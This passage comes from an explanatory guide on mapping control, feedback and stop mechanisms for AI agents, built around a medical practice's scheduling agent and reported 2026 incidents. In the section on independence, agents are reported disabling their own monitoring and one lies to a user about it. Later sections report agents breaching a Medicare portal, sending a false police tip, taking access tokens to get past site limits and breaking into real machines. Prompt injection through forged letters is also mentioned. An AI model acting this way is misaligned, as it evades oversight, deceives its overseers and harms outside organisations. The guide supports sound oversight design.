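The tests are guides, and they can disagree. The receptionist has a goal and authority over the agent, but she can hardly supervise it with only one line of text to go on. It makes sense to treat her as a controller who gets poor feedback. If the analyst removed her because she failed the supervision test, the map would no longer show the problem. Authority is the best guide to which way an arrow points, and failing the supervision test usually indicates a weakness to investigate.

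### Instructed, configured or enforced

The tests do not show how firmly a line holds, and this varies a great deal with AI agents. It helps to mark each downward line on the map as one of three types. An *instructed* line, such as a sentence in a prompt or an email from a manager, depends on the recipient complying. A *configured* line comes from a software setting that works by default but that the agent or its users can change or get around. A *technically enforced* line has a check outside the agent that refuses anything beyond the limit and that the agent cannot switch off.

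The practice could protect wound checks in three ways. It could tell the agent in its prompt never to move them. It could filter them out of the list of visits the agent receives, although the agent could still change one if it found the booking number elsewhere. Or the server that holds the appointment book could reject any change to a wound check from the agent's account.

In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, gives the example of a company that lets an agent pay refunds below $100 but wants a person to confirm anything larger. Basu argues that if the rule is only in the prompt, it remains an instruction. A separate check can inspect the amount and pause the payment before it goes out. Some software for building agents has no reliable point at which to insert such a check, so the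 rule can't always be enforced.

By the tests, the person who writes the prompt and the person who sets the limit both control the agent, so each gets a downward line, and only the marks distinguish them. The check is also a controller because it determines whether each refund can proceed, and anyone who can edit its threshold belongs above it.

A copy of the prompt is enough evidence to mark a line as instructed, and the settings page is enough to mark it as configured. Before marking a line as enforced, someone should try to break it, for instance by telling the agent to move a wound check in a test copy of the book and seeing whether the server refuses.

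### Harder cases

An orchestrator that divides a job among sub-agents, collects their results and can reassign or end a task passes all three tests. Its goal is to finish the whole job, it sees the results, and the software authorizes it to start and stop the others. By contrast, if the coffee shop's inventory agent neither hears back about an order nor can recall it, it does not control the barista agent. Vu and colleagues log every transfer as the same type of event, so an analyst would have to read the code to tell whether a transfer involves control. Some orchestrators are scripts that make no choices and send tasks on in a set order. In that case, the controller is whoever wrote the script, and the script is part of the line, like the satellite that relays a remote pilot's commands.

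A standing approval rule is a control action, and its controller is whoever can change the rule. Under Basu's rule, nobody approves a $60 refund individually, because whoever set the threshold approved all such refunds in advance. The analyst should then find out whether anyone looks at the small refunds afterwards. If nobody does, the map should show that the line has no feedback. The analyst should also write down what the limit applies to, because a limit per refund would let an agent settle a $120 complaint with two payments of $60.

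When a model supplier replaces the version behind the practice's agent, it acts on purpose and has authority over the model. It has no authority over the practice and cannot see the appointment book, and its goal is presumably a better model for all its customers. The supplier therefore controls the agent's model but not the book, and belongs at the edge of the map with a line labelled "replaces model version". The practice's possible responses to an update belong inside the boundary. It might be able to stay on the old version for a while, or test the new one on last month's cancellations before using it with patients.

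Finally, a document can influence an agent without controlling it. If a referral letter includes the words "please see this patient first", the agent might move the patient to the front of the queue. The letter doesn't give its writer authority over the book, so it gets a sideways arrow for other information. A forger might also hide orders to the agent in a letter, an attack called prompt injection. The arrow still stays sideways because the forger, who has a goal and may watch the results, has no right to direct anything.

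The sideways arrow still matters because the agent may treat what it reads as an order. In *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) consider a car that reroutes based on other drivers' traffic reports, and they list deliberately misleading data among the hazards.

### Drawing the map

The first drawing needs only the main boxes, which at the practice might be the manager, the doctors, reception, the agent and the appointment book. To add the next level of detail, McDermott and Folds suggest asking, for each function, what information the operator needs and where it comes from, what actions result and what they act on, and what else could influence those actions. The analyst then adds each answer to the map as feedback, a control action, a controlled process or some other input or output.

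To approve a batch, the receptionist needs the old and new times and the reason for each visit, all of which would have to come from the agent. She sends her approval to the agent, and a ringing telephone or a doctor asking her to hurry could influence her decision. After one pass through the questions, the map has two feedback lines that the practice does not yet provide.

Leveson and Thomas list common mistakes to check for at this stage, and a few more follow from their advice:

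- **Vague labels.** "Command" and "status" could mean anything. "Approve batch" and "number of visits moved" are better.
- **Drawing the equipment.** A line should name what passes along it, such as "cancel visit", and not the button, email or network connection that carries it.
- **A process without a controller.** This is occasionally correct, but it usually means that the analyst has missed someone.
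- **Responsibilities that overlap, or that nobody has.** These are easier to find in the written list than in the drawing.
- **A responsibility without the means to carry it out.** Each one needs a control action and, once the design is far enough along, feedback.
- **Forcing everything into a ladder.** Lines can skip levels. Pilots can bypass the brake computer, and the receptionist may be able to open the appointment book and edit it herself.
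- **Unrecorded assumptions.** If the analyst assumed that the contractor no longer has access, the notes beside the map should include that.

Carlucci and colleagues expect analysts working from the same sources to choose different boundaries and controllers. They see this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and think the methods should make those judgements easy to inspect. That is a good reason to keep the evidence for each line with the map.

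### When a wrong arrow matters

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. They argue that an analyst who draws a control action as feedback will miss it in the third step of STPA, which covers only control actions, but will find the same scenarios in the fourth step, when considering what happens if feedback is missing or late.

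The argument holds for the medical practice. Suppose a doctor can attach the order "do not move" to a visit, and the analyst mistakes it for mere information. In the third step, nobody will ask what happens if the doctor gives the order too late. In the fourth step, the analyst will ask what happens if the information reaches the agent late, and will find that the agent moves the wound check. An order attached to the wrong visit should also turn up if the analyst asks about false information as well as missing information.

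The later steps can correct the direction of a line but are much less likely to recover a missing one. If the contractor who sets the agent's permissions is not on the map, no step prompts the analyst to consider what happens when the contractor makes a mistake. Leveson and Thomas support their claim with reasoning and a single abstract example, not a trial.

The reassurance also covers only hazard analysis. If an organisation uses its map to decide who gets which rights, there may be no third or fourth step to catch the error. If the practice lets controllers direct the agent and lets everyone else only send it information, the doctor in the example will lose the power to protect a visit, because the agent will weigh the order like any other information. The opposite mistake could be worse. If the analyst draws the referring hospital as a controller, whoever sets up the agent may have it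 obey any letter that appears to come from the hospital, including a forged one.

For this use, each downward line needs a note of where the authority comes from, such as a law, a contract clause or a job description. A log showing that the agent has always followed the instructions in the letters would not be enough.

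## Establishing what each controller can observe

Leveson and Thomas caution that a feedback line on a map shows only that a way to send the information exists or will exist. The information may still be wrong, late or missing. The analyst must therefore work out what feedback each controller needs and then check whether the feedback it gets is good enough.

### From a responsibility to the feedback it needs

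Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. For each responsibility, the analyst asks what the controller must believe about the process to fulfill it, and then what information would keep that belief accurate.

In their wheel-brake example, the brake computer must pulse the brakes when the aircraft skids, so its process model has to include whether a skid is happening. They suggest two sources for this, wheel speeds and the inertial reference unit, an instrument that tracks the aircraft's own motion. Using both makes sense because a wheel that has almost stopped turning may mean that the aircraft has almost stopped or that the tyre is sliding, and the aircraft's motion shows which.

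The flight crew must take over if the computer malfunctions, so the handbook suggests giving them feedback about the computer's faults. That seems less complete than the answer for skids, because a computer can report only the faults it detects. A crew with no other feedback would assume the computer was working whenever it reported no faults. A separate reading of how quickly the aircraft is slowing would help.

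The same derivation for the medical practice gives this table:

| Controller and responsibility | What the controller must believe correctly | Feedback that would keep the belief true |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist: refuse any batch that moves a visit past its latest safe date | Which visits have such a date, and whether each new time meets it | Old time, new time, reason for the visit and latest date |
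| Receptionist: cancel a batch that is going wrong | Which changes the agent has made and which are still to come | A running count of changes made and texts sent |
| Doctor: decide which visits must not move | Which visits the agent treats as protected, and whether any has moved | The list of protected visits, and an alert when one moves |
| Practice manager: limit how much the agent does at once | How many changes reception can check properly | Changes per day, time spent on each check, and errors that came to light later |

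The order of work matters because an analyst who starts from the information the software already produces will end up with something like "40 appointments moved, no conflicts". Starting from the belief also shows where a better screen would not be enough. If nobody types the surgeon's latest date into the appointment book, no display can show it to the receptionist, and the practice has to fix the data entry first.

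Controllers also need to know whether their commands took effect. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would open as usual and, short of runway, quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers shut, the engines pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The analyst should therefore ask, for each control action on the map, how the controller would find out that it had not worked.

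Some feedback is so ordinary that nobody records it until it is missing. Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz gave Leveson and Thomas the example of a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the certified aircraft used the same pedals without trouble. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, as a car does. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots pressed the brakes longer and harder than necessary. Stronger pedals or more training would not have supplied the missing feedback.

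When an agent takes over a task, a medical practice should list what staff used to learn in passing, such as a patient mentioning a fever on the phone.

### Five tests for a feedback line

The derivation shows which lines the map should have. The five tests below help the analyst judge the lines that exist.

| Test | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Would the message look different if the process were in a dangerous state? | Good and bad cases produce the same message |
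| Independence | Could the thing being observed write, alter or suppress the message? | The agent's own report is the only evidence of what the agent did |
| Coverage | What can the process do that never appears on this line? | Outsiders or later reviews bring problems to light |
| Delay | How long after an event does the controller know, and is there still time to act? | The news arrives when the change can no longer be undone |
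| Capacity | Can the receiver read, understand and use the message in the time available? | Approvals faster than anyone could read, or alerts that nobody follows up |

A message can fail the content test even if it is true. "No conflicts" probably meant that the agent had not put two patients in the same slot. The receptionist needed to know that no patient would wait too long, and the message had no bearing on that. The weight switches in Moscow had the same weakness, because they were only an indirect sign that the aircraft had landed, though usually a reliable one.

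If a monitor sends messages only when something is wrong, silence can mean either that all is well or that the monitor is broken. A regular signal confirming that the monitor is running removes this ambiguity, provided that someone or something reacts when the signal stops.

### Independence: agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI disclosed two failures of this kind in October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story, an agent doing a repair on 3 October switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been instructed not to send messages while searching the workplace chat history, and treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setting disconnected the program from the monitoring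 system to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

On a map, both monitors would have looked like working feedback lines. But in the first case, the security team would have seen no alerts, as on an ordinary day. In the second, a user who asked the agent got a wrong answer and could learn the truth only by checking the code or hearing from someone who had.

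OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It has suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, and it is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the company did not rate the incidents among its most severe. The motive matters a great deal for predicting what the agents will do next, but much less for mapping control. Each agent was technically able to change the system monitoring it, and an analyst could have found that in the permissions beforehand.

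This kind of dependence also occurs outside AI. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose system for clearing smoke from a malfunctioning lithium-ion battery relied on the equipment whose failure it was meant to handle. When a battery malfunctioned in 2013, the unit that powered the smoke system also shut down, so the valves could not move to direct the smoke out of the aircraft.

An analyst can check independence by tracing each message to its source and asking who can edit that source. At the practice, the agent writes the summary line, while the appointment server produces the log of changes, which is independent of the agent as long as the agent's account cannot alter it. Having a second agent check the first one's work adds some independence, but if both run on the same model, they may well misread a referral letter in the same way.

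### Coverage: a false tip that nobody saw

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In the test, the model generated and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case among several.

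According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic told the police that it discovered the incident on 28 September, more than two months after it happened. Its staff then stopped the testing, and on 7 October the company informed the police, who had not known about the incident.

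The gap in the instructions is a weakness in a downward line. Such gaps are hard to avoid because nobody can list every harmful thing an agent might do on a random web page, so the upward line, which carries feedback, becomes more important. For ten weeks, the test's controllers had no working feedback on whether the agent was writing to other people's websites.

The website's records held the submission and could have given the police feedback, but the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The filter kept a false lead from detectives and also hid evidence of a misbehaving agent from anyone who might have asked where the tip came from. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. Anthropic describes the impact of the cases in its report as minimal, which seems right for this one, but the model's developer can take little credit for that. Organisations that filter incoming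 messages could have someone occasionally review a sample of the rejected ones.

Afterwards Anthropic built tools to detect and block such actions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the tools blocked every disclosed case when Anthropic tested them. This check is necessary, but it is a weak test of coverage because the company already knew about those cases, and it doesn't show whether the tools would catch unknown ones. Anthropic also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Other organisations could take the same approach. If a feedback line fails a test and cannot be repaired soon, the controller can limit what the agent can do in the meantime.

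Besides the two agents that weakened monitoring, OpenAI saw several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. A monitor that has to be attached to each new program will miss any program launched without it.

To test coverage, the analyst can list everything the agent's permissions allow it to do and compare that with a list of everything the feedback covers. The practice's agent can read patient files, change the book and send texts, but the summary line covers only changes to the book. The practice would therefore have no way to notice the agent reading files it had no reason to open.

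### Delay: how the Medicare breach came to light

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and was assigned to research medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

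The government's own systems did not detect the breach. News of it passed through several parties, and each added a delay. The table compares these delays with those for the police tip.

| Stage | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| The developer finds out | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| The developer tells the organisation affected | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
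| Staff there notice the message | 11 September, almost 36 hours later | Not reported |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials hear | Nine days after the developer's message | Does not apply |

Each delay in the Medicare column has a different cause. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing what it called "billions" of past agent runs. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the next delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It then sent its notice to an email address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff check that inbox once a day. They noticed the message on a Friday afternoon, began validating it on the Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on the Tuesday.

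Speeding up one stage would have done little for the others. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* describes how the US government began requiring AI companies to notify affected parties after the Philadelphia case. Such a rule creates a way to pass feedback between organisations that have no other connection, and it can shorten the third stage. It can't shorten the stage in which the developer does not know what its agent has done, which was the longest in both cases.

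*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian investigation will examine why government systems missed the breach. Until the investigation finds an answer, the government's feedback about intruders on that portal includes at least one channel that ran through OpenAI, the developer of the intruding agent.

To test delay on a smaller scale, an analyst can pick a past error and write down when it happened, when information about it first existed anywhere, when that information reached a person, and when it reached someone able to act. The total delay has to be shorter than the time in which the controller can still intervene. For the practice's forty texts, that time was a few seconds.

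### Capacity: how much a reviewer can check

A message can be accurate, independent, complete and prompt, and the person who receives it may still be unable to use it. For routine review, a short calculation will often settle the matter:

minutes needed per day = items per day × minutes for one proper check

The analyst compares the result with the minutes the reviewer has. Suppose the practice's agent proposes 120 changes on an ordinary day. A proper check means reading the reason for the visit, finding the latest safe date and comparing it with the new time, which might take two minutes. That comes to 240 minutes. If the receptionist can spare 60, she can check 30 changes, a quarter of the total, and will approve the rest unread. The practice has several ways to close the gap:

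| Arrangement | Items × minutes | Minutes needed | Minutes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 120 × 2 | 240 | 60 |
| Show old time, new time and latest date side by side | 120 × 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Check only the visits that have a latest date | 12 × 2 | 24 | 60 |
| Free another three hours of staff time | 120 × 2 | 240 | 240 |

Checking only the visits that have a latest date looks best, but it works only if those dates are in the book and something other than the agent picks out the visits. The side-by-side screen leaves no spare time, so it will fail on any busy day.

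Daily averages also hide the times when a controller has too little time to check. On the afternoon the doctor fell ill, the receptionist had forty changes to approve at once. Checking them properly would have taken 80 minutes, and the first patients were already getting ready to leave home. If the log shows that she usually approves a batch of that size in five seconds, she is spending about a thousandth of the time a proper check needs, and retraining her would not make up the difference.

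Sampling is a common compromise, but it catches fewer errors than people tend to expect. If two of the 120 changes are dangerous and the receptionist checks 30 at random, she has about a 44% chance of seeing at least one of them and a 25% chance of seeing a particular one. Over several weeks, sampling can give the practice manager a fair idea of how often the agent goes wrong, but it gives little protection to the patient whose wound check has moved today.

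These figures are upper limits because they assume that a reviewer spots every error in the items she checks. The share of errors caught is the share of items checked multiplied by the share of errors spotted in them. A receptionist who checks a quarter of the changes and spots four in five of the errors in them will catch 20% of all errors. She may spot fewer if the screen first shows the agent's reasons for each change, or if she has gone months without finding an error. The practice can measure the share she spots by planting a few known errors in test batches, which is safer than assuming it.

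Capacity also covers whether the receiver can tell what a message means. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert that reached the right people in good time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity during an evaluation. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face, an AI company, was breached in July. An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent using the same message board a month before the alert, and had also seen agents going online without permission.

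Hindsight makes the decision look worse than it may have been, because accounts of a breach rarely mention the alerts that staff were right to dismiss. Still, the alert would have been more informative alongside the earlier observations. When two feedback lines about the same agents end at different teams, an analyst should ask who, if anyone, sees both.

### Testing the practice's own lines

The practice has three sources of information about what its agent does to the book, and the tests give a different result for each.

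| Test | Agent's summary line | Patients' telephone calls | Server's log of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Fails: looks the same for good and bad batches | Good, for the patient who rings | Old and new times, but not the latest safe date |
| Independence | Fails: the agent writes it | Good | Good, if the agent cannot edit the log |
| Coverage | Every batch, but no individual visits | Only patients who notice a problem and ring | Every change to the book, but no texts |
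| Delay | None | Ten minutes at best, perhaps days | Seconds |
| Capacity | Easy to read, with nothing in it to judge | Many calls at once would block the line | Too long for anyone to read in full |

None of the three is good enough alone, but the log comes closest, and its faults are the easiest to fix. The practice could add the surgeon's latest date to each booking and have the server compare it with every new time before the change takes effect. The receptionist would then see only the visits being moved past that date. That afternoon, she might have seen a single line about one wound check, which she could have read in the time she took to press Approve.

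## Establishing what each controller can stop

Suppose the practice makes that change, and the receptionist sees a warning about one wound check. She can refuse the batch before she presses Approve, but after that she has only the Cancel button. The analyst now has to find out what each controller on the map can stop, how quickly, and what state that leaves the work in.

### Five kinds of stopping

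| Kind | What it does | At the practice | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing in advance | Keeps the action from starting | The receptionist declines the batch | The original problem: an ill doctor and forty patients on their way |
| Pausing | Holds the work so that it can resume | The agent waits after the twentieth change | Half a batch in the book |
| Ending a run | Closes the task for good | Reception shuts down the agent's session | Half a batch, and any texts already queued |
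| Withdrawing credentials | Takes away the account or key the agent uses | The contractor disables the agent's login | An agent that may still be running |
| Reversing the effect | Restores the earlier state, or something close to it | Staff move the wound check back and ring the patient | Texts that patients have already read |

Vendors may call any of these a stop, so the map should specify which kind is meant. Microsoft separates stopping from reversing in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), one of the company's tests checks whether a model halts a file transfer without undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. That seems right, because undoing is a new action with its own risks. If the practice's agent responded to Cancel by moving everyone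 back, staff might already have given away some of the old slots, and forty people would get a second text contradicting the first.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials doesn't require its cooperation, but the agent may have access to other credentials that nobody meant to give it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers. The model then queried the map's server directly for data that normally costs money. Before relying on withdrawing credentials to stop an agent, an analyst should list every account, key and token the agent can find.

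### Five questions for each controller

1. Does the controller have stop authority, the recognised right to halt this action or process?
2. Does it have the technical means, such as a button or command that works?
3. Does the stop reach everything the agent has set going, including sub-agents, queued actions and other systems?
4. Is there time for the stop to take effect before the harm?
5. Is there a safe state to stop in?

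At the practice, the answers look like this:

| Controller | Authority | Means | Reach | Time | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Yes, for each batch | Refuse, or press Cancel | Changes not yet made, but no texts | Plenty before approval, seconds after | Only before approval |
| Practice manager | Yes, for everything the agent does | None without ringing the contractor | Everything the contractor can reach | Depends on whether the contractor answers | Only between batches |
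| Contractor | Only at the manager's request | Disable the agent's account | The book and new texts, but not texts already queued | Minutes, once asked | Only between batches |
| Agent | Nobody has decided | Decline to propose or continue a batch | Its own changes | Faster than any person | Wherever its instructions define one |

The contractor has the strongest means of stopping the agent but no authority to use them unasked, while the manager, who has the widest authority, cannot stop it directly. If the two have never agreed on an emergency telephone number, the practice effectively has no way to shut the agent off on a Saturday.

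### A missing stop and an unused one

The agent belongs in the table because it controls the appointment book and because an agent sometimes has reason to stop before any person does. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was attempting a simulated break-in when it accidentally gave its target a duplicate network address, making the task impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried to exit the task eight times and failed. It then looked for other ways to finish, got onto the internet because staff had misconfigured the test environment, and broke into a real organisation's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. A working exit might well have prevented the attack. Encouraging the model to stop would not have helped, because it had no way to exit.

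The opposite fault is a stop that works but that nobody feels entitled to use. The receptionist might believe that only the manager may cancel a batch a doctor asked for, or fear being blamed if forty patients arrive and nobody is there to see them. The log would contain no cancellations for the past year, but it would look the same if nobody had needed to cancel. New software would not help, even if it had the stop function that some laws require. The practice would do better to write down that anyone at the desk may cancel a batch without giving a reason, and that restarting it takes a doctor's agreement. To find this fault, an analyst can ask staff privately what they think would happen to them if they stopped the agent and turned out to be wrong.

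A stop that shuts down too much can cause the same hesitation. If the only switch also takes down the telephone menu and the prescription line, the receptionist will think hard before using it over one wound check. Shared accounts have a similar effect. If the agent logs in as the receptionist, disabling its account also locks her out of the book.

A stop control that reaches too few agents is harder to notice. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* (2026), roughly 700 OpenAI agents carried out the July breach of Hugging Face, so ending one agent's run would have made little difference. The analyst should find out whether ending an orchestrator also ends its sub-agents. The surest way is to start a harmless job in a test copy of the workflow, end the orchestrator, and check what is still running an hour later.

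### The time test

A stop comes in time only if:

detection + decision + action + delay in taking effect < time to harm

Stopping a mistake involves four delays. Detection lasts from the mistake until someone who can stop it notices. Decision is the time that person takes to judge what to do, and action is the time they take to give the command. The last delay runs from the command until the system carries it out.

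The practice failed this test on the afternoon the doctor fell ill. Suppose its messaging service now holds every text for 15 minutes, and the server flags any wound check scheduled too late. The receptionist looks at the flags between calls, at least every six minutes.

| | Texts go at once, a patient rings | Texts wait, the server flags the change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | Up to 6 minutes |
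| Decision | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Action | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Delay in taking effect | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 14 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Time until the texts go | A few seconds | 15 minutes |

The new arrangement passes with five minutes to spare. A single 12-minute phone call would use that up, since 12 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 16, so the test needs the worst plausible figures, not the average ones. Most of the gain came from delaying the harm, and very little from making people faster. But with the texts held, patients due within the hour may set off before they hear. The practice could text those patients at once and hold the other texts.

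Each loss has its own deadline, so the analyst should run the test separately for each one. A call from the patient would have come too late to stop the texts. But if the surgeon's date was that same day, the practice still had until closing time to get him seen, so a call could still have reversed the loss.

In real incidents, detection often takes most of the time. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 and stopped all the evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, but not a January break-in by Opus 4.6, which it disclosed later. More than six months passed between that break-in and the shutdown, and a faster off switch would have shortened that time by only a few hours.

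### When stopping does damage

A stop is a control action, and in the wrong context it can cause a loss. Suppose the agent moves one patient into another patient's slot, and then moves the second patient to Friday. If the receptionist presses Cancel between the two changes, both patients have the same appointment. If she presses it after the agent has changed the appointment book but before it has texted the patients, forty people arrive at their old times.

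The designer can reduce these risks by choosing the stopping points in advance. The server could apply a batch as a single unit, so that either all forty changes take effect or none do. Or the agent could finish with each patient, text included, before starting on the next. Cancel would then take effect after the current patient, which adds a second or two to the delay but leaves the book consistent. Withdrawing the agent's login halfway could leave the book inconsistent, and the agent could no longer repair what it left unfinished.

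A safe state also requires someone to take over. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, so switching off its autopilot is safe only if a pilot is ready to fly. If reception stops the agent that afternoon, staff have to ring forty patients themselves, so the analyst should check that they still have the list, the time and enough practice to make the calls.

### What deployed agents offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what developers had made public by the end of 2025 about 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants with tools, agents that operate a web browser, and business platforms for automating workflows. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four autonomous agents had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every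 agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started. On six business platforms, an event such as an incoming email could trigger a deployed agent to work with no person involved. That makes the time test harder to pass, because the person who can stop the agent may not know it is running. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can work without it.

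Staufer and colleagues used public documents and correspondence, and did not test the agents. Developers of only four products sent substantive comments. The count of twenty therefore covers only stops that developers described, and does not show whether those stops reach sub-agents or act in time. The four agents with no documented stop may still have one. The products may also have changed in the year since the study. An organisation choosing an agent should ask the vendor how to stop it and then test that method.

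### How people use approval and interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

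Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push newcomers towards approval. The reasons for interrupting matter more here. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. Preventing damage is not among the five most common reasons listed. The study is good evidence that people interrupt to steer the agent, but weak evidence that they would catch a dangerous action.

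Users may not have long to intervene. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who steps away for a minute can miss all of it. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer, is close to what the practice's agent did forty times. Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the real share involving a person is probably lower than 73%. The data also come from a single company's models and lean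 heavily towards software engineering, where people can test work before releasing it, whereas a receptionist can't test a new appointment time.

### Approval, supervision or software limits

Rules that call for "human oversight" often don't specify which arrangement they require. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that such requirements risk codifying vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control. On a control map, an organisation chooses among three arrangements and can use different ones for different actions.

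When a person must approve each action, the agent waits, so this control passes the time test, and the person sees an irreversible action before it happens. Its weakness is the reviewer's attention. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%, and the software developer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests may deserve approval. The receptionist's five seconds per batch of forty is better evidence. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because the agents it sells are worth more when they need less attention, but the limits on reviewers'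 time support it wherever volumes are high.

Under supervision with interruption, the agent proceeds and a person steps in when needed. This suits long tasks whose steps are easy to undo, and lets people save their attention for the moments that need it, but it works only if they notice problems in time. In an essay on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume a model is compromised and ensure that an authorised person can always pause it or shut it down mid-task (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). This "emergency brake" would not rely on the model to recognise its own mistake (Business Standard, *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*). It would give the person the authority and means to stop the agent, but they would also need feedback to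 know when to do so. Another of Nadella's principles is that every meaningful action should leave tamper-resistant evidence that people can read (NDTV Profit, 2026, *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats*).

Microsoft's draft code relies on the model to stop when told. Microsoft's models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not continue working after their authorisation expires, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and a revised version should guide development from 2027. Even then, the code will work only as far as the model complies, whereas Nadella's brake is meant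 to work without the model's compliance. The two fit together well enough, because a cooperative model can finish its current step and report where it stopped, and the brake can be used when a model does not comply.

An agent can also try to obey a stop instruction and still fail. Search Engine Journal describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's staff told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of an online form. It submitted the form several times because its process model of the website wrongly included another confirmation page. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), another Anthropic model broke off its own attack after recognising that it had ended up in a cloud account unconnected with its exercise. By then it had scanned about 9,000 targets, and during the same test it compromised one company's application.

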